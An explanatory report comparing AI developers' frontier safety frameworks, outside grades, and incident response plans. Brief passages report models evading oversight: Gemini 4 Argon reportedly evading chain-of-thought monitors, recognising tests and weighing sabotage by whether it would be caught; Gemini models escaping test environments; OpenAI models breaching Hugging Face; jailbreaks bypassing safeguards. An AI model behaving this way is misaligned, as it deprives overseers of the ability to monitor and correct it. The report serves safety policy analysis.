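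Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness relies heavily on that second kind of evidence. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically and, if necessary, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. The reviewer says this TCL is arguably the most important one to get right, but calls its definition "notably vague" because the framework does not say which tests would show that a model has reached it.

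For either kind of risk, Google can continue developing a model at any CCL without deployment safeguards, as long as it considers the security of the weights adequate. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires the company to halt development at Critical until it has specified both safeguards and security controls.

### The levels and their recommended security

Google recommends a security level for each CCL but not for the TCLs. The numbers correspond to RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

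| Level | What the model can do | Security level | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 (CCL) | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Some of these threats are hard to defend against, so a leak could be very damaging. But the attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. |
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Help the same attackers enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None | None given |
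| Cyber uplift 1 (CCL) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model. But automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so stronger security is probably not worth its cost to innovation. |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself. |
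| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Possibly undermine human control to a significant degree | None | None given |
| R&D acceleration 1 (CCL) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, as shown by actual use | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models. But the speed-up would come from whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less. |
| R&D automation 1 (CCL) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4, by the whole field | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable AI, which could be catastrophic if no defence exists. |

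Google added level 2+ to RAND's scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The added measures may include dedicated insider risk teams and a round-the-clock search for intruders. RAND's SL3 is meant for much the same attackers, so 2+ is a real improvement on the SL2 that Google recommended for misuse until April 2026. However, Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether Google has reached a level.

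Google's reasoning on CBRN is also open to question. Google argues that the people who would benefit most from a stolen model could not steal it, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and then sell or publish them.

Google's acceleration level is less exact than its counterparts at the other two companies, which specify a rate of progress, while Google says only "substantially". A model reaches Google's level only after it has been used to accelerate progress, so any early warning has to come from the alert threshold. The automation level is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean a single team or every team.

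### Comparing Google with its competitors

When Google assesses the residual risk of misuse, it may consider what other companies have released. If another public model has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards, Google's own release is less likely to increase the danger, and strict limits on it would mainly inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI's adjustment clause uses the same reasoning. Both policies have the same weakness, because two companies with poor safeguards can each cite the other's model to conclude that their own release added little risk.

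Google's framework treats competitors' models as one factor among several, though it does not list this factor for the deployment risks of automated research. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google has no special rules for decisions that rely on comparisons with competitors' models, and its framework contains no promise to tell the public when this factor was decisive.

Google also compares itself with competitors when it decides how well to protect its model weights. The framework's security levels are what Google thinks the whole field should provide as a minimum, but a model can pass without reaching them. Google may find its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or it may decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This is weaker than the review's statement that Google "commits to" a higher security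 standard in version 3.1. Google says that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, in which case the loose wording may make little difference in practice.

The case for recommending security to the field, rather than promising it, is that a thief will go to the developer with the weakest defences. If several companies hold models of similar ability, one company's expensive protection does little for the public. Google makes this point about all its security levels, and most firmly about level 4, which it says the field must adopt as a whole. Anthropic takes a similar position on SL4. But the argument may be least convincing at level 4, because the first developer whose model could automate AI research might hold the only such weights. Its own security would then matter a great deal even if no other developer improved theirs.

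### Who decides

The framework repeatedly refers to an "appropriate governance function" that accepts or rejects a risk, but never identifies it. The one-paragraph section on governance states that Google has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has procedures for escalating problems. The reviewer objects that the framework does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI both name the people who decide, which at least lets outsiders hold someone responsible.

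Google makes few firm promises to outsiders. It involves external experts "as needed", but doesn't say when or what they would see. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims to" share information with the authorities where this would help. It promises to review the framework, and its own compliance with it, at least once a year.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not appear to have written a separate document for its legal duties, which the reviewer tentatively welcomes. If Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with California's SB 53, the framework's promises could have legal force. That would make them more valuable but also give Google a reason to word them cautiously.

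### Gemini models from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

| Model | Cyber | CBRN |
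|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Reached the alert threshold, not the CCL | No alert reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Reached the alert threshold, not the CCL | Reached the alert threshold; Google at first could not rule out the CCL, then did |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Reached the alert threshold, not the CCL | Below the alert threshold, under revised definitions |
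| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Reached the alert threshold, not the CCL | Below the alert threshold |

The CBRN column changed after Google revised its framework in September 2025 to consider how much additional harm a model would cause in the real world, rather than mainly what the model could do in isolation. The change does not mean that the newer models were less capable in this area. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks and showed no statistically significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology lab work.

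Google had evidence for the lower rating. Experts who tried to get help with weapons from Gemini 3 Pro mostly found that it was faster than searching the web but lacked the detail a poorly equipped attacker would need. Outside testers agreed that it might save time for people with technical training but was of little use to others. Knowledge tests are also a weak guide to whether someone could succeed in a laboratory. Even so, the ratings from before and after the revision are not comparable, and the revision ended an alert that the previous model had triggered. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

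In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's original test but none of the 13 in a more difficult version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the newer model was more capable but still below the CCL. Because the alert had already been triggered, Google ran additional tests with and without Deep Think, a longer reasoning mode. The model performed considerably worse with Deep Think once Google accounted for the cost of running it, which matters because the threshold is based on attackers' costs.

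Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below the alert thresholds for AI research, although it outperformed people on some research tasks. It cut the running time of one training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It averaged 1.27 on a set of such tasks, where 1 matches the human reference. Beating a person at short, self-contained tasks is therefore not enough to trigger Google's alert for automated research. The model also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently, but its results on the other tests were uneven.

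### Gemini 4 Argon

Argon produced the most serious findings so far. In the executive summary of the model's safety report, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google states that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the CCL for cyberattacks, the CBRN CCL with respect to biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

The word "approaching" is hard to interpret here. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close enough to the cyber CCL in 2025 to reach the alert threshold, so if Google means the word literally, it is reporting little new about cyberattacks. Yet it describes a significant step up in capability and says it has added safeguards in response. Mowshowitz takes the summary to mean that Argon may have crossed the thresholds, and he calls Google's presentation of them confusing. In cybersecurity, at least, the alert threshold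 gave Google more than a year's notice, as intended.

Google responded with a system that monitors AI agents' actions and chains of thought and can call in a dedicated response team. Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors so that its chains of thought stay informative. But according to Mowshowitz, Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to, though this reduces its performance on hard tasks. Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. He quotes it rejecting one act of sabotage because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

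Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also includes new assessments of Google's own research and of the risk of losing control of its models. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, and says that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Both findings suggest that Google had not reached its acceleration level in October, a few weeks before Anthropic declared its own R&D threshold met.

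Mowshowitz thinks these broad assessments work if a company has a strong safety culture, but fail completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He thinks the three largest developers have made reasonable decisions so far, but complains that none will commit to anything.

Google began releasing Argon on 30 September, initially to members of its Fairwind Program. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* describes the program as serving governments and trusted partners that need Google's most capable models for cybersecurity. These users receive Argon without its cyber restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Before a wider release, Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and against malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. It also wanted to improve its monitoring for misalignment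 and make its test environments more secure, because Gemini models had reportedly escaped from them earlier in the year.

It is unclear how far the framework led to the restricted initial release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* attributes the limited access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. It also quotes Google on taking part in a voluntary US government process for testing models before release, but the quoted statement does not mention a CCL. Google's safety report lists Fairwind among its safety and security mitigations, and the framework allows a small release to verified users to count towards an acceptable residual risk. The restriction is consistent with the framework, but Google could have chosen it for the other reasons alone.

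## Policies of other developers and how outside graders score them

Meta, xAI and Microsoft have each revised their policies since METR compared twelve such policies in December 2025. Meta has mostly dropped its test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, xAI has deleted its numerical limits, and Microsoft has added two dangers to the three it already tracked.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

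Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ties its thresholds to the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent. Meta's staff, with outside experts where appropriate, identify an outcome, write threat scenarios that describe paths to it, and work out which abilities a model would need to help someone follow each path. Evaluations then test for those abilities. Meta expects the outcomes to change less over time than the models do, so it thinks thresholds tied to outcomes will last longer.

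Meta chooses these outcomes by almost the same criteria that OpenAI uses for its Tracked Categories. It lists three outcomes in cybersecurity, three in chemical and biological weapons and two in loss of control, an area the previous version did not cover. In one of the more specific scenarios, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so much faster or at much lower cost.

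For loss of control, Meta names two outcomes rather than trying to list the possible catastrophes: losing its ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing its ability to monitor the model in operation. The first could happen because a model behaves differently in tests, or because new abilities emerge faster than Meta can test for them. In the latter case, Meta compares the pace of AI progress with its own capacity for testing, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compare it with a past rate. Meta's comparison is closer to the actual danger, but Meta gives no figure for it.

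Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new version on 8 April. It changed both the tests for Meta's three risk tiers and the labels for its responses:

| Tier | July 2025 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model can uniquely enable a complete threat scenario: "stop development" | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting: "develop with mitigations" |
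| High | The model gives significant help but cannot uniquely enable a scenario: "do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: "deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate or lower | The model gives no significant help: "release" | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario: "deploy" |

Read strictly, a model does not "uniquely" enable an attack if the attacker could use a competitor's model instead. The new wording removes that excuse in most cases. The responses have changed less in substance than their weaker-sounding labels suggest. Meta previously promised to stop development if a model reached the critical tier and the company could not mitigate the risk. It now says it will continue only once it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate, so a model it could not make safe would fail either test.

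The security requirements have a clearer weakness. At the critical tier, Meta will protect the model weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a limit it does not set at the high tier.

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the tier and decide on deployment. Meta promises to publish a report with each release, including any evidence that training changes have made the model's reasoning harder to interpret.

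### xAI's numerical limits

In a framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

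xAI named other benchmarks without setting limits for them:

- the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory skills
- WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge
- BioLP-bench, in which the model has to find a mistake planted in a laboratory protocol
- Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges
- a test of sycophancy, or excessive flattery

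When a developer sets a numerical limit in advance, everyone knows what counts as failure, and the developer cannot easily reinterpret the result afterwards. Because MASK is public, outsiders with access to the model could run that test themselves. But a limit's usefulness depends on what it measures. The biological limit measured how often the model answered, not how much it knew. A new model that was far better at virology but refused just as often would get the same score, even though the answers it did give would be more dangerous.

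The limits were also lax. A model that lied in 49% of MASK cases would pass. If a user had a 4% chance of getting an answer each time they reworded a restricted question, they would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer in 50 attempts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, objected to the same limits in an earlier xAI policy because they were not tied to any threat scenario or safeguard. In the December version, xAI also left itself free to decide that the benefits of a release outweighed the risk shown by a benchmark.

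The next version, by xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains neither limit nor any of the named benchmarks. xAI now estimates the probability and severity of each risk, adds a safety margin and proceeds only if it considers the risk acceptable. The policy refers to "risk tiers" but does not define them.

Other parts of the policy improved. xAI now plans its security with state-sponsored attackers in mind, whereas in December it claimed only enough security to stop a motivated non-state actor. In December it also relied on its basic refusal policy for cyberattacks, because its models were less capable than a human professional. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed specific training, filters and monitoring. But xAI could have kept numerical limits and chosen better ones. Without them, outsiders are much less likely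 to catch xAI breaking its policy.

### Microsoft's four levels and Amazon's single threshold

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) starts with a screening test of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since an easier test would no longer separate strong models. It screens a model at four points between pre-training and deployment, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft examines it more closely and rates each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Two of the scales run as follows:

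| Level | Offensive cyber operations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as programming that takes a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Partly automates separate tasks, helping low-skilled attackers with phishing and similar low-level attacks | Completes tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs help with complex errors |
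| High | Gives low-to-medium-skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Completes a range of tasks worth several days of work, or most coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Gives low-skilled attackers meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, or lets experts attack hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

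Graded levels show when a danger is approaching. The autonomy scale is nearly measurable because it is based on hours of human work, but the scale for CBRN weapons depends more on judgement. The difference between medium and high on that scale can depend on whether an expert gets "some assistance" or "meaningful uplift". Loss of control and harmful manipulation, the two dangers added in February, have no levels yet.

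Microsoft must bring a model rated high or critical down to medium or low before deploying it. It does this by adding safeguards and evaluating the model again, a method OpenAI has abandoned as flawed. Microsoft's low CBRN level includes models that do not respond to dangerous questions. A model with extensive CBRN knowledge could therefore be rated low because it refuses to answer, and a jailbreak would then expose that knowledge.

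If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. This promise makes no exception for competitors' actions, so it is firmer than Anthropic's current commitments. Competitors can still affect whether Microsoft pauses, because it may consider how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

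Amazon sets one threshold each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it publicly until its safeguards are adequate. This is simpler than Microsoft's scale, but it requires no particular action just below a threshold, and Amazon does not promise to halt development above one.

### Developers without thresholds or without a policy

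Three of the policies in METR's comparison have no capability thresholds. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, lists harms to prevent, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA assigns a model to a risk category according to its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy, so the same model could be low-risk in one product and high-risk in another. NVIDIA's policy also includes conditions for halting development. Naver, the South Korean internet company, has a schedule for evaluations and conditions for halting deployment. Judging risk by intended use is sensible for companies whose products have narrow uses, but it works poorly for a general-purpose model because the developer cannot foresee what people will do with it.

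The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, or from Mistral of France, as of 3 June. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one by early 2025.

Although these companies lack a framework, the index credits Z.ai with some incident response infrastructure and measures against threats from internal use, and Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendencies towards misalignment more openly than its peers. Chinese companies work under binding national laws and local regulations, and the index warns its graders against judging them by the Western practice of self-regulation. One reviewer nevertheless called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity" towards the dangers of very advanced AI.

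### How the thresholds for one danger compare

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, describes the companies' biological thresholds as slight variations on a single question. The question is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The excerpts collected by METR and the newer policies show how much the variations matter:

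| Developer and level | Who gets the help | What the model has to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
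| Google, CBRN uplift 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Help enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | The same people without generative AI |
| Meta, High | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | "Substantially contribute" to their success at "complex chemical or biological workflows" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Microsoft, High | "A medium-skilled actor", for example with a science or engineering education | Give "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known threat | Current tools, including open-weight models |
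| Microsoft, Critical | "A low-skilled actor" | "Significantly" lower the barriers to the same thing | Current tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | "A non-subject matter expert" | Enable them to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Other public research or tools |
| Magic | "A non-expert malicious actor" | Enable them to "synthesize a viable pandemic agent" | Not stated |
| G42 | Someone "with only introductory biology experience" | Enable them to develop a biological weapon | Not stated |
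| xAI, December 2025 only | Anyone | Answer at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | Nothing |

Suppose a new model raises a science graduate's chance of producing a known pathogen from 5% to 15%, and a free open-weight model offers almost the same help. OpenAI would probably rate the new model High, because it compares models with what was available in 2021, when neither model existed. The new model would probably stay below Amazon's threshold, because the graduate would still fail 85% of the time and the free model counts as a public tool. Microsoft's rating would depend on how much weight its assessors gave to the free model. Google would have to estimate how many people might try to produce the pathogen and how many it could kill. Under xAI's old rule, the new model would pass if it refused 96% of the restricted questions, but a model that answered 10% of them would fail even if those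 answers were nonsense.

When two companies report that their models are below their biological thresholds, they may be making quite different claims. The gap between OpenAI's and Amazon's baselines widens over time, because OpenAI's stays fixed at 2021 while Amazon's rises with every capable model that anyone makes public. However, a fixed baseline is little help in judging how much danger each new release adds.

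### The outside grades

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published frameworks, divides its assessment into four parts: how a company identifies risks, how it turns its tolerance for them into measurable thresholds, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses a more detailed set of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

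The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four parts for one of the six domains in its index, but its own panel does the scoring. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, then averaged the domains.

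| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI receives a C+ overall in the text of the index, but its score is just below the 2.3 points required for that grade. xAI's grades predate its June policy. The nine developers graded did not include Microsoft, Amazon or the smaller developers.

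Even the best frameworks rarely contain quantitative thresholds, and the index recommends that Anthropic adopt some. xAI had such thresholds but still got a D, because its policy did not link a breach to a decision about deployment. The reviewers' other main complaint was that no independent person or body can stop a release. They criticised OpenAI and Google for this, as well as Meta, whose board has no power over deployment decisions.

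The reviewers also worried that the promises might not last. They thought all four leading companies had weakened their commitments to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, largely because it is the most detailed.

That result illustrates the main objection to these grades, that they measure what companies publish rather than what they do. A company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it, or take good precautions without describing them. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies claim, often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

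The objection applies most strongly to ratings of frameworks alone. The rest of the index includes some evidence of conduct, such as safety benchmarks, lawsuits and the tests companies ran. For example, the risk assessment reviewers criticised OpenAI for completing outside tests only after broad internal use of a model had begun. The overall grade also depends partly on indicators that have little to do with either documents or conduct, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

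## What an AI developer's incident response plan contains

Incident response plans usually follow an outline from computer security. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In 2025 NIST replaced it with a guide organised by the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). The new guide treats preparation as part of a company's everyday risk management, but responders still go through much the same steps.

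*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted the 2012 stages for AI models. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) relates those stages to models that escape human control. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for standard playbooks for model providers, companies that deploy the models, and regulators.

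Suppose a researcher reports a way around the safeguards that stop a developer's model from helping people make biological weapons. The developer has to check the report, decide how serious the problem is, limit the damage, repair the safeguards and work out whom to tell, all while customers continue to use the model.

### Where the companies describe their plans

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. Both are internal, but its Frontier Governance Framework summarises them in less than two pages. The safety plan covers more than the incidents the law requires OpenAI to report, and uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making". The cybersecurity plan may also cover some reportable incidents. Separate plans make sense when different specialists handle stolen passwords and dangerous answers, but the summary does not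 explain which plan takes precedence when a model breaks out of a test environment, which is both a safety failure and an intrusion.

In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop internal procedures for pausing training when a model reached a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and responding to severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in deployed models. It also promised to run exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave these commitments half marks because the policy did not describe the procedures or mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident.

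Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3. The contents list for version 3.1 has no section on incidents, and neither does version 3.4. Anthropic now covers incident response in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. This gives incident response more legal weight than it had under the voluntary policy. However, Anthropic's announcement says only that the framework covers how the company responds to safety incidents, and doesn't mention the exercises.

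A company without a plan could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. METR (2025) revised it that November and added a section on risk reports for internal use. The August text, which METR does not present as ideal, has a section called "Serious incident response readiness" that deals almost entirely with finding, documenting and reporting incidents. A developer that copied it would still have to work out how to stop the harm.

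### How an AI incident differs from a computer intrusion

In an ordinary intrusion, responders look for an attacker, shut them out and restore the system from a clean copy. If the model itself caused the harm, restoring the same weights leaves the cause in place. Responders also need more evidence, because login records are not enough to explain why a model took an action. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists what else to examine: the model, its data, the prompts and outputs, the sources it retrieved, the tools it was allowed to use and its authority to make decisions.

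The harm may also happen at a customer's site, where the developer can see the requests its model receives but not what the customer's equipment does with the answers. If a power company used a model to help run its network, for example, only the company could switch to manual control. *SoK* therefore recommends that operators plan how to work manually or at reduced capacity, and that they coordinate with the vendor while preserving evidence.

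The developer may also have no patch for a flaw in a model. A programmer can often fix a conventional software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can edit with the same precision. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability, so someone may later find another way to reach it.

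A model can also become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer raises the number of prompts users can send each hour, which makes it practical for the first time to run the model as an autonomous agent. Some people then use those agents for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. Such a change can spread much faster than a new model, which takes months to develop, and pre-release tests may not have covered it.

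A developer cannot recall weights it has published. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, because developers largely cannot enforce the restrictions on a model that anyone can download. They also advise developers to be careful with partners who hold copies of the weights, since shutting off the developer's own service does not necessarily shut off the partner's.

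### Preparation and named roles

Before an incident, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the conditions that trigger a response, builds the tools to restrict the model, and decides who may use them. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to write the right to restrict a model into customer contracts and to agree on fallbacks for customers in safety-critical fields. Otherwise, staff may learn only during the emergency that a hospital, for example, depends on the model.

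One recommendation is to give the whole process a single clear owner, possibly a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock. The centre would analyse logs, collect intelligence about attackers and respond to incidents. It would need help from the people who build and use the model, because they are better placed to recognise unusual behaviour.

METR's template instead has the heads of research or product manage the response to serious incidents, because their activities create the risk. A manager without responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This separate monitoring matters because a head of product has an obvious reason to keep the product running. Internal auditors check that the process works, and a board committee or independent body oversees it.

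Answers that companies gave to a survey are more specific than most of the published frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI has response leads, on-call rotations in several departments and thresholds for escalating a problem. It did not give the thresholds. Z.ai claimed to have:

- a documented emergency plan with a trigger for using it, a named incident commander and a duty roster covering every hour of the week
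- the ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, which it had tested in the previous year
- at least one full live drill in the same period
- contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour protocol for reaching them

An outsider would want to know these details about any developer, but nobody outside Z.ai appears to have verified them. The comparison with other developers is therefore weak evidence of who is best prepared, since a company that left the question blank may have a better plan.

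In the example, preparation determines whether the researcher's message reaches someone who can act on it that night. The person on call needs access to the logs, a tested way to tighten the safeguards and a list of customers to warn.

### Detection

Developers rely on their own monitoring and on outside reports to detect incidents. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, escalation by employees, support tickets and reporting forms, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. METR's template adds police reports, research papers, incident databases and signs that criminals have used the model in known malware.

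Outsiders can report security flaws to Anthropic through a form and jailbreaks or other safety problems by email, and the company offers bug bounties. Employees have an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services and a forum for general concerns. For models under its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

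Reports from outside the company are especially important when safeguards are bypassed, because a filter that misses a dangerous answer usually triggers no alert. The developer may therefore first learn of the bypass from the person who found it. Paying for reports gives that person a reason to tell the company rather than sell the method.

Automated monitoring, by contrast, raises too many alarms. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff receive 10,000 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce that number but miss more real cases. O'Brien and colleagues warn of both errors and add that capable attackers or the models themselves may evade standard monitoring.

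Detection also fails if nobody acts on the signal. After its models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of monitors flagging concerning activity in a model's reasoning or actions. The goal applies to training, evaluations and employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI's governance framework gives no response times for the products its customers use.

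### Is it an incident, and how serious?

OpenAI's safety plan contains procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, ranking its severity and notifying the right teams. The public summary omits the definition of an incident and the severity scale, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would treat a confirmed bypass as an emergency or as routine maintenance. OpenAI says it decides separately whether the law requires a report, which is sensible because staff can start limiting the damage before lawyers have classified the event.

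After receiving the researcher's report, the developer first tries to reproduce the bypass in a controlled setting. If it works, its severity depends mainly on what an attacker could do with it. A method that produces general textbook information is less serious than one that produces detailed laboratory help. A method is also more serious if anyone can copy it from a website than if it takes an expert several weeks. The worst case is a "universal" jailbreak, which works on almost any prohibited question. Anthropic offers substantial rewards for finding these.

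A developer often has to act before it has all the answers, and OpenAI now has a default for this situation in its research work. The most severe alerts, such as those for the violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is the right default when a mistake could be irreversible and a pause would lose only some research time.

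The same default would be much more disruptive for a product that many people depend on, because anyone could interrupt the service by sending a plausible but false report. A developer could reasonably begin with a smaller measure, such as tightening the filters on biology questions while staff investigate.

OpenAI also plans to set severity thresholds for misalignment that appears during reinforcement learning. It would contain the problem immediately, deal with it during the training run or fix it before the next run, depending on the severity. The technical report that describes these responses doesn't give the thresholds.

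### Containment, from a blocked account to a withdrawn model

O'Brien and colleagues call the measures for restricting a released model "deployment corrections". They sort them into five groups, which the table applies to the reported bypass:

| Group | What the developer can do | Effect on the reported bypass |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain users, or keep access only for approved ones | Stops known abusers, but others can still use the method |
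| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Slows attackers who need many attempts |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, reset sessions, shorten the text a model can handle at once, limit its autonomy or withdraw customers' ability to retrain it | May block the method, along with some legitimate biology questions |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only specialised versions or cut off tools such as web browsing | Does little if the attacker needs only written answers |
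| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off its servers, delete it or bar its return until an independent review | Ends misuse through the developer's service, and all legitimate use as well |

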